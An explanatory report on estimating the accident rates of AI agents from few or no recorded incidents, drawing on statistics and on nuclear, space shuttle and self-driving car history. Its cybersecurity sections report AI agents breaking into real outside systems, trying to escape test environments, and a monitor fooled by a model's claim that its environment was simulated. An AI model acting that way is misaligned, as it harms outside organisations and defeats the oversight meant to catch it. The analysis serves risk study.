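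For low-stakes uses, growth in the number of users gives a lower limit on growth in total use. The share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs grew by 31% in the year to November 2025, and the share of firms using it is growing by about 50% a year. Each user is also likely to hand over more work as agents improve. If the work handed over per user doubled every year while the number of users grew by half, total use would triple each year. Low-stakes use therefore seems likely to grow by a factor of 1.3 to 3 a year, or about 2 to 27 over three years. Use of a single product can grow much faster, as when the number of Claude Code users doubled in roughly six weeks in early 2026.

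High-stakes uses in which a person still makes the decision have probably grown more slowly. The share of doctors asking AI for a second opinion rose from 11% to 12% in a year, which is growth of about 9%. Counting the growth in AI users, the share of all firms in the Goldman Sachs survey that used AI for financial analysis rose from about 10% to 36% in two years, or about 90% a year. Both figures are imperfect, because the doctors answered before most current models existed and a small firm's bad budget rarely hurts anyone outside it. They still suggest growth by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9 a year, or 1.3 to 7 over three years.

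High-stakes uses in which an agent acts without approval are too rare and too poorly counted for anyone to estimate how fast they are spreading. They could grow tenfold in a year and still be a small part of the total. They could also add more risk than all the other uses, because nobody is there to catch the agent's errors.

In the invented example at the start, the expected number of serious incidents was 0.1 a year. If only exposure changed, and it grew within the range for supervised high-stakes uses, the expected number three years later would be between about 0.13 and 0.7 a year. The chance of at least one serious incident in that year would be between about 12% and 50%.

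## How to estimate an accident rate from few or no accidents

The figure of 0.1 serious incidents a year in that example was invented. An insurer would replace it with a measured rate by dividing the number of past accidents by the exposure. This works well for car crashes, but a new AI system may have had one serious accident or none. With none, the estimated rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low. Statisticians have several methods for records that are short or contain no accidents. These methods are simple enough to do on paper, but they rely on assumptions that AI systems can easily violate.

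### What a clean record proves

If accidents happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per unit of exposure, the chance of exactly *k* accidents in an exposure of *T* is

*P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!*

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*, and equals 1 when *k* is 0. This is the Poisson distribution. For a record with no accidents, only e^(−λT) remains.

A forecaster who has seen no accidents can still estimate an upper limit on the accident rate. The limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate λ at which the chance of seeing no accidents in time T, e^(−λT), is 5%. That makes λT about 3, so the limit is about 3/T, or 3/n after n separate trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without an accident, its operator can say with 95% confidence that accidents happen in fewer than 0.3% of such tasks, though the real rate may be far lower.

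Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit on the rate after one event is 4.74/*T*.

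Measuring the rate takes far longer than setting an upper limit on it. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

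AI agents build up exposure much faster than test cars. Anthropic's internal agents worked about 22 million hours in August 2026. But a car maker hears about every fatal crash, while the harm an agent does can go unnoticed for months. Developers also replace their models several times a year, and one model's accident-free record is only indirect evidence about the next.

### From an upper limit to a best guess

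An upper limit is useful in a safety argument, but a forecaster also needs a best estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. After *k* accidents in *n* trials, the chance of an accident in the next trial is

*(k + 1) / (n + 2)*

The rule assumes that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the trials began. After 1,000 tasks without an accident, it gives a chance of 1 in 1,002, about a third of the upper limit. Before any trials, it gives one half, which is absurd for something like a crash on a new airliner's first flight. A good method should use what people already know before the trials.

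For a Poisson rate, statisticians usually express that knowledge as a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate seems at the start. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and its average is *a*/*b*. A forecaster can think of them as imaginary experience, with *a* accidents in *b* units of exposure. After *k* real accidents in a real exposure of *T*, the best estimate becomes

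*(a + k) / (b + T)*

In the invented cases below, three forecasters all start with an estimate of 0.1 serious incidents a year, but with different levels of confidence.

| Imaginary experience | Estimate after five years with no incident | Estimate after five years with one incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 incidents in 1 year | 0.017 a year | 0.18 a year |
| 1 incident in 10 years | 0.067 a year | 0.13 a year |
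| 10 incidents in 100 years | 0.095 a year | 0.105 a year |

A single incident makes the least confident forecaster's estimate 11 times higher than a clean record would, but it hardly changes the most confident forecaster's estimate. Two people can therefore correctly calculate different accident rates from the same five-year record, because when the record is short, the estimate depends heavily on what each person believed at the start.

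There is a shortcut for records that consist only of time. If nothing has happened in *T* years, and every rate seemed equally plausible at the start (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0), the chance of at least one event in the next *t* years is

*t / (T + t)*

After five years without an accident, the chance of one in the following year is one in six, or about 17%. But this treats every year as equally dangerous, which is wrong for a technology whose use is growing. If use doubles each year and the first year's use counts as one unit of exposure, the five years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and the sixth year adds 32. The chance of an accident in the sixth year is then 32/63, or about 51%, and it stays near one half for as long as use keeps doubling.

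That result is too pessimistic because the shortcut starts by treating very high accident rates as no less plausible than low ones. A more reasonable starting belief would give a lower number. Even then, if use doubles every year, a history without accidents is less reassuring than its length suggests, because the coming year will contain more use than all previous years combined.

### One in 47,000 or one in twelve

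Two sets of cybersecurity tests show how hard it is to interpret a measured rate. In both, AI agents meant to attack practice targets acted against real outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. (Anthropic's internal monitor blocked a matching share of decisions, but this is a coincidence.) The UK's AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

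On the published figures, AISI's rate is about 3,900 times as high as Anthropic's, a gap too large for chance to explain. With three events, the 95% interval for Anthropic's rate runs from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. The interval for AISI's rate runs from about 4% to 15%.

Some of the gap arises because Anthropic counted incidents and AISI counted runs. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company, so its rate per run is one in 23,500. AISI's 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, these formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists them as a single incident. Counted that way, AISI's rate is one incident in 122 runs, about 385 times Anthropic's incident rate, so the choice of unit alone can change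 the gap by a factor of ten.

The two organisations also set different thresholds. Anthropic reported cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. AISI included failed attempts, such as malicious code that a human maintainer rejected, and found no resulting real-world harm. Some of AISI's ten runs probably wouldn't have met Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic's 141,006 runs may include failed attempts that the company didn't report.

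Anthropic's denominator is also less informative than it looks. It is the number of runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents all happened in environments built by one partner, Irregular, where a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs took place in those environments. If 1% did, the rate there would be about one run in 235. The length of the runs matters too, because those that led to incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which leaves far more time for something to go wrong than a short exercise would.

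AISI's conditions made trouble more likely. Its 122 runs all came from a single evaluation on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the exercise's scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although agents also broke rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Both organisations had switched off the usual filters against misuse, so the filters don't explain the difference.

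The choice of models also had a large effect on the overall rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 AISI runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. By the rule of three, their combined rate could be as high as 7%, so AISI's results don't show that these models are safe. With fewer runs of Mythos 5, the overall rate would probably have been well below 8%.

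Even AISI's interval of 4% to 15% is too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them. A forecaster could reasonably use AISI's figure as a rough guide to what happens when very capable agents attempt hard hacking tasks with open internet access and no filters, but it would be a poor guide to agents doing tasks such as booking flights.

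### What a search can miss

Anthropic's count of three incidents was incomplete. According to its later assessment, the company had relied on an AI agent to search its records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, such as records of training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

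| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: incidents per transcript in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic: incidents per run in the original search | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic: affected runs per run in the original search | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI: incidents per run, if all the actions are one incident | 1 in 122 |
| AISI: affected runs per run | 1 in 12 |
| AISI: affected runs per run of Mythos 5 | 1 in 5 |

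The search that found the most incidents also has the lowest rate in the table. The rate fell by a factor of 2,600 because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which this kind of failure was very unlikely, not because its models had become that much safer. A developer that wanted a reassuring number could do the same on purpose.

Missed incidents, by contrast, make the measured rate too low. If a search finds a share *d* of the incidents, the real rate is the measured rate divided by *d*. The original search found at most three of four incidents, so *d* was 75% or less. The same correction changes the upper limit in the rule of three from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*), so a developer whose monitor catches only half of all incidents must double the upper limit it claims.

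Nobody can measure *d* directly, because that would require counting the incidents that every search has missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release the fish they catch, then make a second catch. If it contains nearly all the marked fish, few fish have escaped both catches. Anthropic's wider search found all three of the original incidents, which similarly suggests that few or none remain. But the method only works if the catches are independent, and Anthropic's searches both relied on AI. By the second search, the company also already knew what such an incident looked like.

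Evidence suggests that AI reviewers can share a blind spot. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was a simulation. When staff removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A developer that relied on this monitor alone would probably have recorded the run as free of incidents.

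### Staging the failure

When real failures are too rare to count, testers can create the situation that leads to them and see what a model does. The rate in real use is then

*how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it*

A few hundred runs are enough to estimate the second part. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system. In a test of 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence that the newer models behave better in this situation. With so few runs, the difference between 31% and 33% is too small to distinguish from chance.

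The percentages can't be read as accident rates, because the software that ran the exercise tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every run where a model did severe harm, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often comparable situations arise in real use. A model that fails in 30% of them would cause 0.3 incidents per million tasks if they arise in one task in a million, but 300 if they arise in one task in a thousand. Staged tests are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are a poor way to predict when an accident will happen.

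### What public databases count

Databases of public incidents cover the ordinary use that tests leave out. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms, mostly from news reports. Its incident numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. The total for 2024 was 233, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index.

The entries vary widely. Those at the top of the list in September 2026 included an AI transcription tool that put a false claim of drug use in an Australian patient's medical record, a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track a woman. None of these harms resembles an AI agent departing from its task, so a forecaster who wants a rate of control incidents can't use the unfiltered total.

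Many events enter the database late. Two reports added in September 2026 cover a Kansas police case from October 2022 and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. The totals for recent years will therefore keep rising, and a fall in the latest year may just mean that editors haven't caught up.

The OECD runs a separate monitor, which labels events as incidents or hazards and uses AI to write their summaries. It puts all three of Anthropic's break-ins in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The AI Incident Database gives each break-in its own number, according to its *Incident 1629*, so adding or comparing the two databases' totals would make little sense.

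A team at a forecasting hackathon projected that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, which is growth of 43–62% a year over five years. The team used a Poisson model with a change of slope in 2021, when the number of recorded incidents began to climb faster. The share of American firms using AI has recently grown by about 50% a year, so the forecast is roughly what one would expect if the number of recorded incidents per user stayed the same.

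When the team tested the model on 2022–2024, it did not always beat a simple average of recent years, although it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The model treats incidents as independent and lets growth continue forever. It also predicts only recorded incidents, which depend on who records them. The team notes that one person compiled about half of the database's reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall sharply without AI becoming any safer.

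### Fifty-nine incidents or tens of thousands

Counts of misbehaving agents differ even more. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of public cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, reported tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, hundreds of times as many as in the ledger.

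Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* explains that the larger figure covers both testing and real use, and both failed and successful attempts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* points out that companies run so many tests that even a low failure rate can produce a total this large. For example, in tests that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could not complete without escaping its closed environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents, perhaps without affecting anyone outside the company.

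The number of known incidents also rose because people were looking for them. In mid-September, someone familiar with OpenAI's review estimated that the company had found about 25 incidents of unwanted behaviour by its agents. The number kept growing as staff went through old logs, according to a Reuters report cited in HotNews.ro's *Marile companii de AI investighează zeci de mii de incidente*. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a surge that month, even for incidents that happened long before.

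The ledger has the opposite problem, since it leaves out incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so on 30 October, about half of the incidents from late August that companies would eventually disclose were probably still missing. The true delay may be longer, because the median excludes incidents that are still undisclosed. Only 12% of the disclosures named the exact model and version, so nobody can use the ledger to work out which models fail most often.

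The 59 cases are best treated as a lower limit on harmful agent incidents. The count in the tens of thousands is unverified and includes misbehaviour of every degree. Dividing either number by the amount of agent use would not give a reliable accident rate, because the first would make the rate too low and the second would mix real accidents with staged ones.

### Whether past accidents are comparable at all

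All these calculations use past events to estimate a risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the one being forecast. A car insurer can use other drivers in the same city, and a different choice of data might change the estimate by about 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable cases for human extinction caused by AI.

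One way to estimate an accident rate from few or no accidents is to use a theory that connects small events to large ones. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough about how frequency falls with size to estimate the rate of impacts that nobody has seen. No one has a comparable theory for AI. Another way is to trust people with a good forecasting record, but such people disagree widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

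A good record on ordinary questions wouldn't show whose estimate of a rare disaster was right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

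They accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and accident rates are much easier to estimate than the chance of extinction. Agents have acted against outsiders often enough for people to count the cases. More severe accidents are harder to estimate. If no AI accident has yet reached California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, the formula *t*/(*T* + *t*) can estimate the chance of one in the next year (*t*) from the number of years without one (*T*). Counting from the launch of ChatGPT, about four years ago, gives 20%. Counting from 2012, when the current style of AI took off, gives about 7%, and counting from 1956, when the field got its name, gives 1.4%. The highest estimate is 14 times the lowest, and the formula can't show which starting date is right.

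This is a strong reason to distrust any single number for a rare disaster, but a weaker reason to give up estimating. An insurer that sets a premium, or a regulator that approves a system, acts as if the risk had some value, even if nobody writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using extinction forecasts in public policy, and grant that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. If an estimate is given as a range with its reference class, others can at least see where they disagree.

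Narrower questions are easier to answer with confidence. If a hospital tests an AI dosing tool on 3,000 past cases, and pharmacists who check every answer find no dangerous errors, the hospital can estimate that the rate of such errors for similar patients is below about one in 1,000. This estimate no longer applies once the supplier updates the model or doctors start using the tool for patients unlike those in the test.

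## What earlier technologies show about first accidents

People started using many dangerous machines before anyone could measure how often they would fail. Steam boilers, aeroplanes and nuclear reactors all had a period without a disaster, and engineers and officials had to guess how long it would last. A forecaster can now check how long each period lasted and how accurate some of the guesses were.

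| Technology | First use | First widely reported death | First disaster | Experience by then | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure steam boilers | About 1800 | 1803, an explosion at Greenwich | By 1838, when the steamboat *Moselle* blew up and killed more than 100 people | Nobody counted | Explosions became rare after inspection laws and design codes |
| Steam passenger railways | 1825 | 1830, on the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway | 1842, near Versailles, more than 50 dead | 17 years of service | Far fewer deaths per mile travelled |
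| Powered aeroplanes | 1903 | 1908, a passenger of Orville Wright | 1947, an airliner in Colombia, 53 dead | 43 years of flying | Less than one fatal accident per million airline flights |
| Nuclear power reactors | 1951 | 1961, three operators in Idaho | 1986, Chernobyl | Under 4,000 reactor-years | One accident with melted cores (Fukushima) in about 11,000 more reactor-years |
| Space shuttle | 1981 | 1981, two technicians in a launch-pad test | 1986, *Challenger*, seven dead | 25 flights | One loss in the next 110 flights |
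| Automated share trading | 1970s | None known | 1987, when automated selling probably deepened a crash | Nobody counted | One faulty program cost Knight Capital over $400 million in 45 minutes in 2012 |
| Self-driving cars | 2009 | 2018, a pedestrian in Tempe | None so far | – | Fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the largest service |

The disasters differ greatly in size because no single threshold suits all seven technologies. A minimum of 50 deaths would exclude the shuttle and share trading. Chernobyl would qualify only if estimated later deaths, mostly from cancer, were counted, since about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. The first deaths are also uncertain. Boilers had killed locomotive crews before 1830, but the best-remembered early railway death is that of William Huskisson, a member of parliament.

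All six technologies that killed people did so within about ten years. The shuttle's first deaths came less than a month before its first launch, when two technicians died after breathing nitrogen during a test. The first disaster usually took much longer, from 11 years for share trading to 43 for aeroplanes.

However, these delays are better measured by use than by years. The shuttle had its disaster in less than five years, after only 25 flights, whereas airliners had made a vast number of flights before one killed more than 50 people. An AI model can reach millions of users in its first week, so the decades that airliners took don't imply that AI will take as long.

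### Counting melted cores

The nuclear industry offers a good test of official estimates because its experts wrote theirs down in advance. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million for each year a reactor operates. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. No reactor accident has quickly killed thousands of people, so the record doesn't refute this estimate, but the estimate was only a collection of opinions.

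The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tried to calculate the risk instead, using fault trees. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as a melted core, and lists the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers then calculate the probability of the event from how often each part fails. The NRC's own history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), reports that some officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The data were too limited for precise results, but the team presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

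The study predicted one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. At the predicted rate, the expected number of accidents over that period was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. The predicted rate was therefore probably too low, but by how much depends on which accidents are counted.

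Nobody disputes that Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) were significant nuclear accidents. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts no others in over 18,500 reactor-years in its *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. But three cores melted at Fukushima, so Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) give a range of three to five events in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting ask whether accidents at one site are statistically independent. At Fukushima they clearly weren't, since the same tsunami disabled all three reactors.

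*General Conclusions*, a book chapter on military and civil nuclear accidents, counts 11 melted cores in 14,400 reactor-years. Eight older accidents and the three Fukushima reactors would give that total. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, lists some of the older cases. An experimental reactor at Santa Susana in California partly melted in 1959, and 47 kilograms of uranium dioxide began to melt during refuelling at the Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux power station in France in 1969.

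| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 18,500 | 1 in 6,200 | 3 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Sornette and colleagues, with three at Fukushima | 5 | Up to 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Benjamin and colleagues, early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |

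The study covered American reactors, which differ from the Soviet type at Chernobyl, so its defenders can argue that Chernobyl doesn't count against it. By the time Benjamin and colleagues wrote, the United States had accumulated roughly 4,000 reactor-years, and one core had melted in a reactor of the kind the study examined. The prediction implies an expected 0.2 such accidents over that time and an 18% chance of at least one, so the American record alone is only weak evidence against it.

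People can repeat this defence after every accident. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, other countries usually respond that they build and operate their reactors differently and that they understand the science. Each reason may be true, but anyone who accepts these reasons every time will have hardly any accidents left to learn from. AI developers can say much the same about a rival's model, an older version or an unusual test.

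*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that no authoritative and comprehensive public record of nuclear plant accidents exists, so it reconstructs one from published literature. AI incident databases, which also rely on published reports, are therefore no worse off than the records of a much older and more closely regulated industry.

The 1975 study failed mainly because it left out some causes of accidents. Benjamin and colleagues explain that poor control room instruments, which the study had not included, helped turn the fault at Three Mile Island into a meltdown. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not model. Only Fukushima came from a recognised type of risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so the calculation was reasonable for the failures it covered.

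### Fewer accidents, but not milder ones

Core meltdowns are too rare to show a trend, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents of all sizes from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, including a value for lives lost. They found that accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s. The rate dropped significantly after Chernobyl, then levelled off at an estimated two to three accidents a year for every 1,000 reactors.

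The median cost of a nuclear accident fell from $283 million to $77 million after 1980, but extremely expensive accidents made up a larger share. An accident ten times as costly as another was only about 3.5 times as rare, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. Some of the fall in the median may have come from better reporting of small accidents, but that wouldn't explain why the largest accidents became so large.

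Sornette and colleagues had studied an earlier collection of 99 accidents and found that accidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, while the ratio of large accidents to small ones stayed the same. The two studies differ on whether that ratio rose, but neither found that it fell. The industry seems to have become better at preventing accidents but not at containing them. In terms of the formula at the start, the fault rate fell but the share of severe outcomes did not. Forecasters shouldn't assume that both will fall together for AI.

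Wheatley and colleagues also predicted a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. No such accident happened in the decade to 2025, which is weak evidence against their model because their model implied a 50% chance of that outcome.

### What Feynman found at NASA

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

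The lower figure didn't come from a better method. The launch site's safety official had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

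NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses was 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'. The managers' exact figure is uncertain, because a NASA official later gave the estimate from before *Challenger* as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Even on that figure, the chance of two or more losses was only about 1 in 11,000.

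NASA flew the shuttle 24 times without a loss before the *Challenger* accident. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the chance of a loss was below about 1 in 8 per flight. Benjamin and colleagues report that engineers later used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate the early risk, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first launch. Hamlin (2011) writes in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights. If the risk stayed at 1 in 12, NASA was lucky to make 24 safe flights in a row, which had only about a 12% chance of happening.

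The successful flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case it had burned through a third of a ring's radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was three times as deep. Officials therefore claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designer never meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that something is wrong, and its depth doesn't measure how much strength remains.

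NASA officials also relaxed their definition of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. This removed near misses from the record when they would have been most useful, though the change may have been defensible, since Feynman accepted that inspections might catch cracks in time.

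NASA had little interest in calculating the risk formally. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count for anything." A formal calculation would have helped, but it would still have understated the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found.

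### Why the estimates were too low

Rocket engineers have found similar errors in other programmes. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk models usually describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have removed many of its early faults. New rockets therefore fail more often than the models predict.

Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, mainly blame the neglect of human error. They reviewed more than 50 aerospace failures and found that human causes greatly outnumbered faulty hardware. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong number in the flight software. Staff checking the software missed the error, and the tests used default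 values instead of the values meant for the flight. AI developers face the same problem when they test a model in conditions that differ from those in which people will use it.

Benjamin and colleagues examined rocket, reactor and other records and found that hidden risks were commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. They were smaller for a rocket that reused a proven design and up to nine times as large for one developed under extreme time pressure. As a rough correction, the researchers suggest adding about four times the known risk for new technology built in a hurry by an organisation that values cost or schedule at least as highly as safety.

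Suppose an AI developer adds up the chances of every failure it has thought of and finds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. The fivefold correction for failures it missed would raise this to 1 in 2,000. Most of the data behind the correction came from rockets, and nobody has tested it on AI, so it is more useful as a reminder that a list of known failures is incomplete than as a precise adjustment.

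### Two accidents with self-driving cars

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each new classification erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

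Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining safety driver was looking at her phone. The person meant to catch the software's errors was the weakest part of the system, as with the Meta employee who followed an agent's bad advice.

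Uber's fleet had driven roughly two to three million miles in automated mode by the time of its fatal crash. At the death rate of human drivers, the chance of a death over that distance is only 2–3%. This suggests that Uber's cars were less safe than human drivers, though one death can't prove it. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had by then driven about five million miles without killing anyone. Adding Waymo's miles to Uber's raises the chance of at least one death at the human rate to about 8%, which makes the accident less surprising. The first death in an industry can therefore be better evidence about one careless operator than about the technology.

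The second accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors controlled. According to *Risk Amplifiers*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the driverless car was arguably not at fault for this collision. But the car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about six metres. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, which would have been sensible if nobody had been under the car.

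Government investigators alleged that Cruise at first hid how serious the accident was. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Nobody died in the accident, but it helped to end one of the two largest driverless services in the country. Forecasts that extrapolate growth in use should allow for such reversals, which can delay the next accident by taking systems out of use.

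Waymo kept growing. According to the company, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Waymo's own researchers calculated that the cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found two insurance claims for injuries, where human drivers would have had about 26.

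Neither comparison is fully independent, and Waymo chose the cities and roads where it drove. But the difference is large enough that its cars were probably no more dangerous than human drivers on those roads. The evidence on deaths was much weaker, because by September 2025 Waymo had covered less than half of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires.

### How quickly technologies become safer

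If engineers fix the cause of each failure, the failure rate should fall as experience accumulates. A common learning curve assumes that it falls quickly at first and then approaches a lower limit. If λ₀ is the rate at the start, λₘ the lowest achievable rate and ε the experience so far, in flights, hours or miles, then

*λ(ε) = λₘ + (λ₀ − λₘ) × e^(−kε)*

The constant *k* sets the speed of learning. Benjamin and colleagues found a value of about 0.018 per flight for the early risk of four rocket families, including the shuttle, so the chance of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights. For a hypothetical rocket that fails once in 10 flights at first and could at best fail once in 100, the curve with this *k* gives a failure rate of 5.4% after 40 flights and 1.2% after 200.

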